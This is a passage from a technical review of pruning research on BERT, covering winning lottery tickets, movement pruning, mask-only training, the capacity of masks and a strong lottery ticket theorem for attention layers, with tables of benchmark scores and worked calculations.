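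In larger networks with random initial weights, including transformers, researchers had found tickets only by resetting the weights to a point slightly after the start of training. BERT's tickets worked from θ0, and resetting to a point between 5% and 50% of the way through fine-tuning brought no notable improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining, like the early phase of training in other networks, produces weights that tolerate sparsity. That fits the starting-point account well, though the early phase of training might itself build useful mechanisms.

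### Why the mask matters for weights but not for heads

A simple calculation shows why random masks do so much damage. The cosine similarity between a weight matrix $W$ and its pruned version is

$$\cos(W,\,m\odot W)=\frac{\lVert m\odot W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

because the deleted entries contribute nothing to the product of the two. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, found that the weights in almost every BERT matrix roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For such a matrix, the similarity comes out as follows:

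| Weights removed | Smallest first | At random |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Magnitude pruning at 70% sparsity keeps every weight matrix close to the original, while random pruning produces matrices that only loosely resemble the originals. The errors accumulate over 12 layers.

The same arithmetic complicates the control with shuffled weights. The ticket's mask marks the positions of large weights, but after shuffling, those positions hold a random sample of all the weights. At 70% sparsity, the surviving weights are on average only about 62% as large as the ticket's. The shuffled network therefore differs from the ticket in scale as well as arrangement, so its score of 70.1% may understate how much the sizes of the pretrained weights contribute by themselves.

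Random structured pruning leaves the surviving heads intact, whereas weight pruning removes some weights from every head. Gordon and colleagues found that at 60% sparsity, magnitude pruning had removed between 55% and 65% of the weights in each head.

Chen et al. and Prasanna et al. therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. They removed units of different sizes, pruned to different sparsities and had different standards for success. Random structured subnetworks performed nearly as well as good ones, but even the good ones did not match the full model, which Chen et al. used as their standard of comparison.

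One comparison holds sparsity nearly constant. In their experiment with small MNLI subnetworks, Prasanna and colleagues kept about 30% of the weights in BERT's heads and feed-forward blocks, roughly the same share as in the MNLI ticket.

| What the mask removes | Chosen mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and blocks | 76% | 75% |
| Individual weights | 82.6% | 67.5% |

Pruning individual weights works better than structured pruning when the mask is well chosen, but worse when the mask is random. The size of the pruned unit thus seems to explain much of the disagreement, although the researchers also searched far more thoroughly for the mask when pruning individual weights.

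The amount of pruning also matters, but its effect differs between the two methods. In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) removed between 10% and 80% of BERT's heads and blocks. With light pruning, subnetworks made of the most important heads and blocks did better than random ones and slightly better than the full model. Keeping an average of 87% of the weights raised the mean GLUE score from 82.8 to 83.7. With heavy pruning, the advantage over random subnetworks disappeared. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for individual weights. On the three tasks they plotted, random masks came close to good ones only at sparsities of 10–20%, if at all.

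The gain over the full model is probably smaller than it looks, because Liang and colleagues chose the best sparsity for each task on part of the same development set they used to report scores. Their result still limits the claim that all structured tickets win. Prasanna and colleagues had mostly tested subnetworks so small that the differences had faded.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects the parts of θ0 that a task needs, pruning after fine-tuning should work better than pruning before it, since the fine-tuned weights would show which ones matter. Gordon and colleagues tested this by magnitude-pruning BERT-base either before or after fine-tuning. To prune before fine-tuning, they removed weights gradually over 10,000 further steps of pretraining, continued pretraining for another 90,000 steps and then fine-tuned. In a third condition, they set the same weights to zero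 but let them change again during fine-tuning, which deletes the information those weights held from pretraining without making the model smaller. The table shows average accuracy on MNLI, QQP, QNLI, SST-2 and CoLA.

| Weights removed | Pruned before fine-tuning | Zeroed, then free to change | Pruned after fine-tuning | Pruned at random before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
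| 40% | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| 60% | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 71.6 |
| 90% | 73.4 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |

Removing the smallest 30–40% of the weights has almost no effect on performance, which is unsurprising because it barely changes the matrices. Beyond that point, pruning after fine-tuning was no better than pruning before it. Randomly pruned models did much worse, even though they also had the extra pretraining in which to recover.

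Fine-tuning did not help because it barely changed the ranking of the weights by magnitude. Masks from before and after fine-tuning differed in less than 6% of their entries, and weights moved on average by no more than about 4% of the length of the ranking. Longer training made little difference. A magnitude mask from a fine-tuned BERT therefore mostly reflects which weights were already large in θ0 rather than what fine-tuning selected, so winning tickets found with such masks provide limited evidence about the reuse account.

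The third condition gives more direct evidence of what pretraining contributes. After enough passes over the training data, the models with zeroed weights fitted it as well as the unpruned model did, but they still scored lower on new examples. At 40–60% sparsity, models whose zeroed weights were allowed to train again did almost no better than models whose weights stayed at zero. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the deleted weights held information that the task data could not replace. If pretraining only made the training loss easy to reduce, restoring the missing parameters and training for longer should have recovered more of the accuracy.

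### Transfer between tasks

A mask that captured the mechanism for one task should suit that task better than others. To test this, Chen and colleagues found a mask at 70% sparsity on each task, reset the weights to θ0 and trained the subnetwork on every other task. They counted a transfer as successful if the mask did at least as well as one found on the target task itself.

Masks rarely transferred between tasks, and only three of the 11 tasks produced masks that transferred to more than two others. The MNLI mask transferred to four tasks, the SQuAD mask to three, the MRPC mask to one, and the WNLI mask to none. Masks from larger datasets tended to transfer better, but similarity between the tasks made no visible difference.

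The criterion is strict, however, because even if two masks are equally good, the transferred one will score slightly lower about half the time by chance. When Chen and colleagues allowed a loss of 2.5 points, masks from seven of the 11 tasks transferred to at least half of the others. Most masks are therefore somewhat specialised to their own task but still usable on others.

The exception was the mask from masked-word prediction, which at 70% sparsity did as well on every task as that task's own mask. They call it universal for this reason, though on some tasks it scores well below the full model. On CoLA, the full model scores 54.5, the masked-word mask 46.7 and CoLA's own mask 39.4. Hossain, Samad and colleagues (2026), in *BnBERT-iPET*, used the same method to remove 90% of the weights of a Bengali language model.

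The amount of pretraining text does not explain the advantage on CoLA. When Chen and colleagues limited the masked-word search to 8,576 examples, the size of CoLA's training set, the mask still scored 44.2. On SQuAD, the mask from an equally limited masked-word search scored 86.1, slightly below the 86.4 scored by SQuAD's own mask.

At the sparsity of each task's smallest winning ticket, the mask from masked-word prediction equalled or beat the task's own mask on MNLI, QNLI, SST-2 and SQuAD, but was about 1.5 points worse on QQP and MRPC and 2.2 points worse on CoLA. Task-specific pruning thus has a small advantage at these sparsities.

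These results are evidence against the idea that each ticket isolates a ready-made mechanism for its task. A mask chosen without any entailment labels scored 82.6% on MNLI, the same as the mask found using 36 passes over MNLI. The tickets seem to preserve something more general, which could be a shared set of language mechanisms or weights that train well.

Chen and colleagues also report that the masks for different tasks had over 90% of their pruned weights in common, and they found it surprising that such similar masks transferred so poorly. But the masks differ proportionally more in the weights they keep. If two masks each remove 70 weights out of 100 and 63 of those are the same, each mask keeps 30 weights, and the other removes seven of them, almost a quarter.

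### Movement pruning

Magnitude pruning mostly reads off the sizes of the pretrained weights. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, instead scored each weight by how fine-tuning changes it. After $T$ training steps, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$S_{ij}^{(T)}=-\alpha_S\sum_{t<T}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^{(t)}W_{ij}^{(t)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss and $\alpha_S$ is the learning rate for the scores. Gradient descent moves a weight against its gradient. Each term is therefore positive when the step takes the weight away from zero and negative when it takes the weight towards zero. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks one weight from 0.10 to 0.08 and grows another from 0.02 to 0.04. Magnitude pruning keeps the first and movement pruning keeps the second.

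Sanh and colleagues trained the weights and scores together, gradually tightening the mask to keep only the highest-scoring share of weights. A "soft" version keeps every weight whose score passes a threshold and adds a penalty that pushes the scores down. The scores of weights outside the mask continue to change, so a weight can return if it becomes useful. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and QQP and F1 on SQuAD with 10% and 3% of the weights in BERT's layers remaining.

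| Task | Full model | Weights kept | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 10% | 77.8 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 3% | 68.9 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 10% | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 3% | 72.1 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |

With 3% of the weights remaining, or about 2.6 million, soft movement pruning loses 5.5 points on MNLI and 2.1 on QQP. Magnitude pruning was better when more than 70% of the weights remained. This makes sense if light pruning mainly needs to preserve the pretrained model, while heavy pruning requires identifying which weights the task can do without.

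Magnitude pruning may have done poorly in this comparison partly because of the procedure. At 90% sparsity on QQP, it scored 78.8% for Sanh and colleagues, who pruned within a single run of six to ten passes, but 90.0% for Chen and colleagues, who repeated fine-tuning 22 times to find their mask. The studies may also count sparsity over different sets of weights, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

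Movement pruning's results fit both the reuse and the construction account, even though the method looks like a direct test of what fine-tuning selects. A weight that moves away from zero may belong to a pretrained mechanism that fine-tuning strengthens or to a new connection that starts out near zero. Sanh and colleagues found both large and small weights among those with high scores. The subnetworks are also not winning tickets, because their weights keep their fine-tuned values instead of being reset to θ0.

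When movement pruning could keep any 10% of the network's weights, it kept many more in the lowest layers than in the highest, where fine-tuning changes attention most. One explanation is that the task depends on low-level processing from pretraining and needs only a small amount of new computation at the top. But the experiment did not compare what the surviving weights did before and after training.

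### Masks that preserve the pretrained model

The success of the masked-word mask suggests that a good ticket is one that keeps the pretrained model working. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training*, tested this idea by training masks for that purpose. They froze the pretrained weights, started from a magnitude mask and adjusted it on Wikipedia text without any task labels. One version minimised the error in predicting masked words. Another made the subnetwork's internal vectors match those of the full model, with the loss

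$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\frac{1}{L\,n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\cos\left(H^{T}_{l,i},H^{S}_{l,i}\right)\right)$$

where $H^{T}_{l,i}$ and $H^{S}_{l,i}$ are the vectors for token $i$ after layer $l$ in the full model and the subnetwork. They then fine-tuned the subnetworks on six GLUE tasks and SQuAD.

The trained masks scored higher on average than iterative magnitude pruning at sparsities from 60% to 90%. At 70% sparsity, they reached the best score of iterative magnitude pruning with 8.4 times fewer training iterations. Across methods and sparsities, subnetworks that predicted masked words better before fine-tuning generally did better on the tasks afterwards. This is the weight-pruning result that most favours reuse, because it links task performance to how much of the pretrained model's function survives.

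Liu and colleagues point out exceptions to the link between word prediction and task performance. At 50% sparsity, further gains in word prediction brought little or no improvement on the tasks. At 60–80%, subnetworks found by a single round of magnitude pruning predicted words worse than random subnetworks but learned the tasks better. They must have kept something useful for training that did not show in their word prediction. At 90%, all the methods did poorly, with average scores about half of the full model's.

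The successful masks differed. The least similar pair came from iterative magnitude pruning and from mask training on word prediction, although both methods used the same pretraining task and both outperformed pruning once by magnitude. Liu and colleagues suggest that the space of possible masks contains several separate regions of winning tickets. If so, learning a task doesn't require any particular set of weights, even though the great majority of random sets are inadequate.

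### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

BERT is too complicated for anyone to list what a ticket's weights compute before training. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies networks small enough to make this possible. Each network learns a logical formula that is true when all four variables in at least one group are true. A neuron can detect a group by responding positively to all four of its variables, so a detector can be recognised by its four positive signs. Other neurons count as evidence that the formula is false, and these have one positive and three negative signs.

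The network first mixes its inputs with a matrix $C_0$ and then applies the weights $W_1$. The response of each neuron to the original variables is therefore

$$C_1=W_1C_0$$

Pruning changes $W_1$ to $m\odot W_1$. Every entry of $C_1$ combines many weights, so the mask changes a neuron's whole pattern of responses. In one example, applying the ticket's mask to the random initial weights created many detectors before any retraining.

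Bebchuk and Shavit then compared tickets with subnetworks chosen by random masks that kept the same number of weights. After training from the initial weights, the tickets averaged 76.7% accuracy and the random subnetworks 73.6%, while the full network reached 77.1%. Before training, about 37% of all possible detector sites were within one sign of a correct pattern in both kinds of subnetwork. But of the sites that became detectors during training, 69% in the tickets had started within one sign of their final pattern, compared with 55% in the random subnetworks.

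In this setting, a ticket preserves partly formed detectors that training can complete. Retraining often rebuilt a detector for the same group in a different neuron. Training builds the detectors but starts from patterns that are already nearly right, so neither the reuse account nor the construction account describes this well.

These networks started from random weights, whereas θ0 comes from long training and may contain finished mechanisms. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas. Their result is useful for BERT mainly as an example of a ticket that succeeds, and depends heavily on its mask, without containing a working solution at the start.

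### Trainability and existing mechanisms

Winning tickets in BERT also don't show how much of the mechanism for a task was already in the pre-trained weights θ0, because researchers measure a ticket's success only after retraining it on all of the task's labelled training data, with every surviving weight free to change. If θ0 already contained a mechanism for comparing two sentences, the ticket could keep it and retraining could adjust it. If θ0 contained only general language processing, retraining could build the comparison from that. In either case, we would expect a score close to that of the full model.

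The controls rule out some explanations. Keeping an arbitrary 30% of the pretrained weights is not enough, and neither is using the ticket's mask with random values. The result with shuffled weights is also evidence against the view that pretraining helps only by giving the weights a suitable overall scale, although shuffling also changed the scale of the surviving weights. The arrangement of the pretrained weights evidently matters, but this could be because it already performs part of the task or because it lets training find a solution quickly.

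A winning ticket is therefore evidence that a sparse part of θ0 can be trained, but not that the mechanism for the task existed before training.

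## Learning a task only by switching pretrained weights off

Mask-only training leaves the pretrained weights frozen and selects only which ones to switch off, whereas retraining a winning ticket can change every surviving weight. In 2020, two groups found that BERT can learn many tasks this way almost as well as by ordinary fine-tuning. The reuse account predicts this result, which is the strongest evidence for it from any pruning experiment. The main objection is that choosing a mask with millions of entries is itself a way of learning.

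### How to train a mask

Mask training derives each weight's mask entry $m$ from a trainable score $s$. For image classifiers, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) used a threshold $\tau$ in *Piggyback*, setting $m=1$ if $s\ge\tau$ and $m=0$ otherwise. Zhao and colleagues used the same rule for BERT. Radiya-Dixit and Wang instead kept each weight at random, with probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$.

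Neither rule has a useful gradient, so training updates each score with the gradient for its mask entry, as if the entry could vary smoothly. This is the straight-through method. For a layer that computes $y=(m\odot W)x$, the threshold version is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m_{ji}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_j}\,w_{ji}\,x_i,\qquad s_{ji}\leftarrow s_{ji}-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m_{ji}}$$

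where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product $w_{ji}x_i$ is the amount that the weight adds to output $j$. If that amount pushes the loss up, the score falls. A weight that is off still receives a gradient, so training can switch it back on.

Suppose a layer has these frozen weights and this input:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

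The model chooses the label with the larger output, so it chooses the second, but the correct label is the first. Take the simple loss $\mathcal{L}=y_2-y_1$, start every score at 1, and set the threshold to 0.5 and the learning rate to 0.3. The gradients for the four mask entries are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and two updates change the scores as follows:

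$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1.3&0.4\\0.85&0.7\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.2\\0.7&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first update switches off the weight of −1, and the outputs become 1 and 1.5. The second switches off the lower right weight, and the outputs become 1 and 0.5, which gives the correct label.

The remaining weights have kept their values, but the layer's first output, which was the difference between the two inputs, is now a copy of the first input. Switching weights off can therefore uncover a working mechanism by removing interference, or create a new one from the pretrained weights that remain. A high score after mask training could result from either.

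Mallya and colleagues froze an image network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, then trained one mask for each of five new datasets. On a dataset of car models, the masked network had an error rate of 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for a fully fine-tuned network and 54.7% for the unmasked network with a new output layer. Masking also matched fine-tuning on hand-drawn sketches, which look little like photographs.

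### Switching off as little as 1% of BERT

Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained masks on BERT-base for eight GLUE tasks, starting with every weight switched on. They trained the small output layer in the usual way. Scores in the table are F1 for QQP and MRPC, correlations multiplied by 100 for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracies for the other tasks.

| Task | Training steps | Weights switched off | Fine-tuned | Masked |
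|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 36,816 | 12.9% | 84.3 | 81.5 |
| QQP | 34,113 | 12.6% | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| QNLI | 9,822 | 10.3% | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| SST-2 | 6,315 | 7.4% | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| CoLA | 804 | 2.9% | 55.2 | 50.8 |
| STS-B | 540 | 2.2% | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| MRPC | 345 | 1.3% | 90.7 | 91.3 |
| RTE | 234 | 1.0% | 67.1 | 68.8 |

Masking scored 2.8 points lower than fine-tuning on MNLI and 4.4 lower on CoLA, but slightly higher on MRPC and RTE. Those two gains are probably noise, because each masked score comes from a single training run and the gain on RTE amounts to about five of the 277 validation examples.

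Radiya-Dixit and Wang suggest that complicated tasks need more weights switched off than simple ones. But the share of weights switched off in the table exactly follows the number of training steps, which could also explain the differences. RTE is not easy for BERT, but its training set is small, so the mask had little time to change.

Every score started at 5, and $\sigma(5)$ is 99.3%, so the coin flips switched off about 0.7% of the weights at random before any training. Much of a small figure like the 1.0% on RTE could therefore be chance, which would mean that the improvement came from switching off fewer than 1% of the weights.

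Switching off 1% of the weights is still a large change compared with ordinary fine-tuning, because it changes fewer weights but changes each one much more. If those weights are of average size, removing them turns each weight matrix by about 6 degrees, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on RTE turned BERT's attention matrices by about 0.2 degrees.

When Radiya-Dixit and Wang started training with some of the smallest weights mostly off, they also found good masks at every higher sparsity they tried, up to about 40%. Beyond that, pruning by magnitude while training the weights worked better than learning a mask.

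### Which weights the masks remove

Mask training switches off larger weights than magnitude pruning would. On MNLI, the weights it switched off had an average magnitude of 0.032, while the smallest 12.9% of BERT's weights average 0.0033. Still, the masks seem to remove weights of ordinary size, although Radiya-Dixit and Wang conclude that they remove important weights of large magnitude. If BERT's weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 12.9% should be about a tenth as large as the average weight, which puts the average at about 0.032.

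Radiya-Dixit and Wang also found that masks for different tasks had little in common. In the value matrix of the first layer, the weights removed for different tasks did not overlap much more than random masks would. This is weak evidence for RTE and MRPC, since zeros that come from coin flips overlap only by chance. The evidence is stronger for MNLI and QQP, whose masks removed far more weights than the coin flips can explain.

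Zhao and colleagues used a measure that sets aside the weights that were off from the start. For two tasks whose masks start from the same initial mask, they divided the number of entries where the trained masks differ by the total number of entries that training changed:

$$d=\frac{\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert_1}{\lVert m_1-m_{\text{init}}\rVert_1+\lVert m_2-m_{\text{init}}\rVert_1}$$

The dissimilarity is zero if both tasks changed the same entries and one if they changed entirely different ones. Masks tended to be dissimilar even for similar tasks, and more so in the higher layers. Different random seeds also produced different masks for the same task, with similar task scores.

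The simplest version of the reuse account doesn't easily explain this. If BERT had one ready-made mechanism for comparing sentences, masks for the same task should all rely on it. They could still be doing so if the mechanism can be strengthened in many interchangeable ways, such as by removing different sources of interference. The overlap figures cannot rule this out, because they compare lists of weights rather than what the masked models compute.

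### Masking and fine-tuning on eleven tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained only the mask. They also masked the new output layer, so its weights kept their random starting values. They left the word-piece vectors and the first two layers unmasked and started with a random 5% of the other weights off. The table shows average scores over four random seeds for BERT and for RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text. The last six tasks are not from GLUE.

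| Task | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| CoLA | 59.6 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| RTE | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| QNLI | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Tweet sentiment | 86.6 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Question type | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| News topic | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
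| Parts of speech | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Named entities | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Choosing what happens next | 80.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.7 points for BERT. They also have similar error rates on the five tasks with public test sets, so their similar performance does not depend on tuning to the development data.

RoBERTa is a partial exception, since its masked version scored lower than its fine-tuned version on all eleven tasks, usually by less than two points but by nine on RTE. That nine-point loss erased the entire advantage that RoBERTa has over BERT on RTE after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RTE's small training set may be responsible, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because masked BERT lost nothing on the same data.

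The starting mask also affected scores, which were best when it turned off 3% to 10% of the weights and poor when it turned off 95%. Masking the upper layers usually worked better than masking the same number of lower layers. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the lower layers hold general information that is best left intact, which fits the reuse account.

Masked and fine-tuned models also generalised similarly. After training on the film reviews in SST-2, masked models scored 84.8% and fine-tuned models 85.3% on reviews from another film site. Both did worse at classifying the sentiment of tweets than a model that always gives the most common answer. The two methods may therefore lead to similar solutions, although models that rely on similar cues could behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

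Zhao and colleagues tested how the two solutions are related by mixing their weights:

$$\theta(\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+\gamma\,\theta_{\text{masked}},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1$$

On MRPC and SST-2, accuracy stayed nearly constant all the way between the two solutions. It did change between the pretrained weights and either solution, so BERT is not simply insensitive to changes of this kind. The two methods apparently reach the same broad region of good solutions. This would happen if both adjust the same pretrained mechanisms, or if θ0 lies beside a wide basin, as the starting-point account proposes.

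### Masks over random weights

Mask training also works on untrained networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* explains this by describing masking as a form of training. Magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that were shrinking towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. Applying such a mask from a trained digit classifier to the network's random initial weights raised accuracy from 10% to nearly 40% without further training.

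Training the mask directly worked much better. Over random weights, a learned mask reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on small colour photographs, compared with 97.7% and 75.4% for ordinary training. Scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones raised the mask's accuracy to 97.8% and 71.7%.

Ramanujan and colleagues masked a large random network to reach 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a smaller trained network, but ordinary training brought the same large network to 78.1%. On small photographs, their masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. When a mask kept nearly all of them, the network's output was close to random. Pretrained BERT, by contrast, learned RTE and MRPC with about 99% of its weights still on.

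In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) tried the same approach on transformers. They generated one layer of random weights and reused it for every layer of the model, with a different mask for each. On German–English translation, the best mask reached 29.5 BLEU with random word vectors and 31.0 with pretrained ones, compared with 34.7 for a trained transformer. A random model twice as wide reached 34.1 with pretrained word vectors.

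They also built models of this kind for QQP and MNLI, with RoBERTa's architecture and pretrained word vectors. These reached 79% of a trained RoBERTa-base's accuracy on one task and 91% on the other. These percentages overstate how much the masked models learned, since always giving the most common answer on QQP is already right 63% of the time. Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks over pretrained weights kept 97% of BERT's fine-tuned score on MNLI and 99% on QQP. Pretraining clearly helps, but a model can learn a good deal of both tasks through masks over random layers.

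### A theorem for attention

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that works without any weight training. Mathematicians had proved that such tickets exist in several kinds of network, but no proof covered attention layers until Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues gave one in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (November 2025).

The theorem concerns two attention layers with $H$ heads each. The target layer can have any weights, as long as none of its query, key, value or output matrices lengthens a vector. The other layer has random weights, with query and key weights drawn evenly between $\pm n_K^{1/4}$ and value and output weights between $\pm1$. Its inputs have $d_1$ numbers and its outputs $d_2$, the same as the target's, but its heads must be wide enough:

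$$n_K\ge C\,d_1\log\frac{8H\alpha^3d_1^{3/2}}{\varepsilon},\qquad n_V\ge C\,d_1\log\frac{2H\alpha d_1\sqrt{d_2}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $n_K$ is the length of a head's query and key vectors, $n_V$ is the length of its value vectors, $\alpha$ limits the size of the inputs, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, there is a mask that brings the random layer's output within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every token, however long the input is.

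The proof relies on attention scores depending only on the product of the query and key matrices, so the mask does not have to reproduce either matrix separately. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the mask determines which terms to include. With $k$ terms there are $2^k$ possible sums, so the error of the closest one shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The required width therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The same argument applies to the product of the value and output matrices.

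A fine-tuned attention layer is one possible target, so with enough width, a mask can approximate its function using weights that contain no trace of the task. This weakens the inference that a mask must be selecting something learned in pretraining. But BERT's heads are far too narrow for the theorem to apply. With 12 heads, 768 inputs, the smallest permitted $\alpha$ and an error of 0.01, the theorem requires $n_K$ to be about 22,000 times $C$, whereas BERT's $n_K$ is 64. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, and BERT has one after every block.

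The theorem also guarantees only that a mask exists, and gradient descent may not find it. Otsuka and colleagues trained masks over versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer, with random weights. Enlarging the random query and key weights by the factor their proof suggested brought the masked models' loss closer to that of trained models. This is encouraging for mask training in practice, but the task was next-word prediction on a large body of text, which provides much more training data than RTE.

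### How much a mask can store

A simple calculation shows how much freedom a mask has. The number of bits needed to record which fraction $p$ of $N$ weights is off is approximately

$$\log_2\binom{N}{pN}\approx N\left[-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

A mask that switches off 1% of the about 85 million weights in BERT's heads and feed-forward blocks can hold about 6.9 million bits. RTE's training set has about 2,500 examples with two possible labels, so its labels contain at most about 2,500 bits, and the mask could store them more than 2,000 times over. MNLI's 393,000 three-way labels contain at most about 620,000 bits, and a mask that switches off 12.9% of the weights can hold about 47 million.

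The mask could therefore have learned a lot, despite the small percentages in Radiya-Dixit and Wang's results. Switching off 1% of the weights leaves ample room to create a new mechanism or memorise the training set. But the masked models were tested on examples they had not seen, where memorised labels would not help, so they must have learned something more general or found it in the pretrained weights.

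### Shuffling and rounding the pretrained weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang tested whether the pretrained weights were necessary by shuffling them and training a mask on the result. On MRPC, the F1 score fell from 91.3 to 81.2, the same score a model would get by labeling every pair a paraphrase, so the masked model had learned nothing useful about the task. Chen and colleagues also found that shuffled pretrained weights make poor winning tickets.

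The experiment with shuffled weights cannot establish Radiya-Dixit and Wang's conclusion that good masks exist only for pretrained weights. They apparently started with every shuffled weight switched on, as they had with the pretrained weights, and random networks do badly when nearly all their weights are on. The learning rate could also explain the poor result, since even on the pretrained weights, a rate ten times smaller gave an F1 of only 82.0. A fair test would have used several learning rates and started with about half of the shuffled weights off.

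The failure may not be specific to masks either, because Kovaleva and colleagues got the same score on MRPC when they trained all of BERT's weights from a random start. MRPC has only about 3,500 training examples, which may be too few for any method to learn the task without pretraining. Like the shuffled tickets, the control shows that the arrangement of the pretrained weights matters, but it doesn't show that those weights already contained a complete mechanism for recognising paraphrases.

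Rounding the weights is a less drastic change. Wang (2020), in *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, stored each pretrained weight with fewer bits before training the mask, again on MRPC. BERT-base had an F1 score of 90.4 with the original weights and 89.4 with 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 different values. With 2-bit weights, the F1 score fell to 81.2. Mask training therefore needs the pattern of the pretrained weights but not their exact values. This result doesn't show whether the mask uses a working mechanism or just a good starting point, since either might survive moderate rounding.

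### Masks with too little room to learn

Giving a mask fewer entries limits its capacity to store a new solution. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) reduced the number of entries by letting each one control a group of weights. Their standard mask had one entry per neuron in BERT-base, about 55,000 in total. They tested it on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named-entity recognition, with an ordinary trained output layer.

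They then repeated the experiment with random weights in all of BERT's layers, keeping only the pretrained word-piece vectors. The table compares the masks with full fine-tuning from the same starting weights. Scores are F1 for named-entity recognition and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Mask, pretrained layers | Mask, random layers | Fine-tuning, pretrained layers | Fine-tuning, random layers |
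|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 86.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 68.1 | 93.7 | 81.8 |

The parsing results are much stronger evidence than the MRPC control that masking reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning reached 79.1 from random layers, so the training data were sufficient to learn a good deal of parsing from scratch. Masking the same random layers reached only 54.3, which shows that it was a poor way to build a parser. Since masking came within three points of full fine-tuning on pretrained layers, most of what it needed must already have been in those layers.

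Memorizing the training labels cannot explain the result. The parsing data have 12,541 training sentences, and each word needs a label, so a mask with 55,000 entries is too small to store the answers. The output layer could store more, but it was the same for pretrained and random layers. The tagging result is weaker evidence, because a word's identity is often enough to determine its part of speech and the random version kept the pretrained word vectors.

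Cao and colleagues used only 72 mask entries, one for each weight matrix in BERT's layers, and accuracy on tagging and parsing was still high. Such a mask can do little more than disable parts of layers, and residual connections would then carry the output of lower layers up to the classifier. The mask may have worked by giving the classifier access to grammatical information that BERT computes in its middle layers and partly overwrites later.

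The location of the surviving weights also depended on pretraining. When Cao and colleagues pruned as heavily as they could without losing too much accuracy, the surviving weights for tagging were concentrated in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for named entities were in higher layers than either. In the random model, the surviving weights were spread evenly across layers. This is what one would expect if the mask kept computations that pretraining had already placed in particular layers.

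Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning for parsing alters most of BERT, but a mask can get most of the way to the same score by only switching pretrained weights off. Fine-tuning may therefore alter far more than the task requires, which makes the extent of its changes weaker evidence that it builds new abilities.

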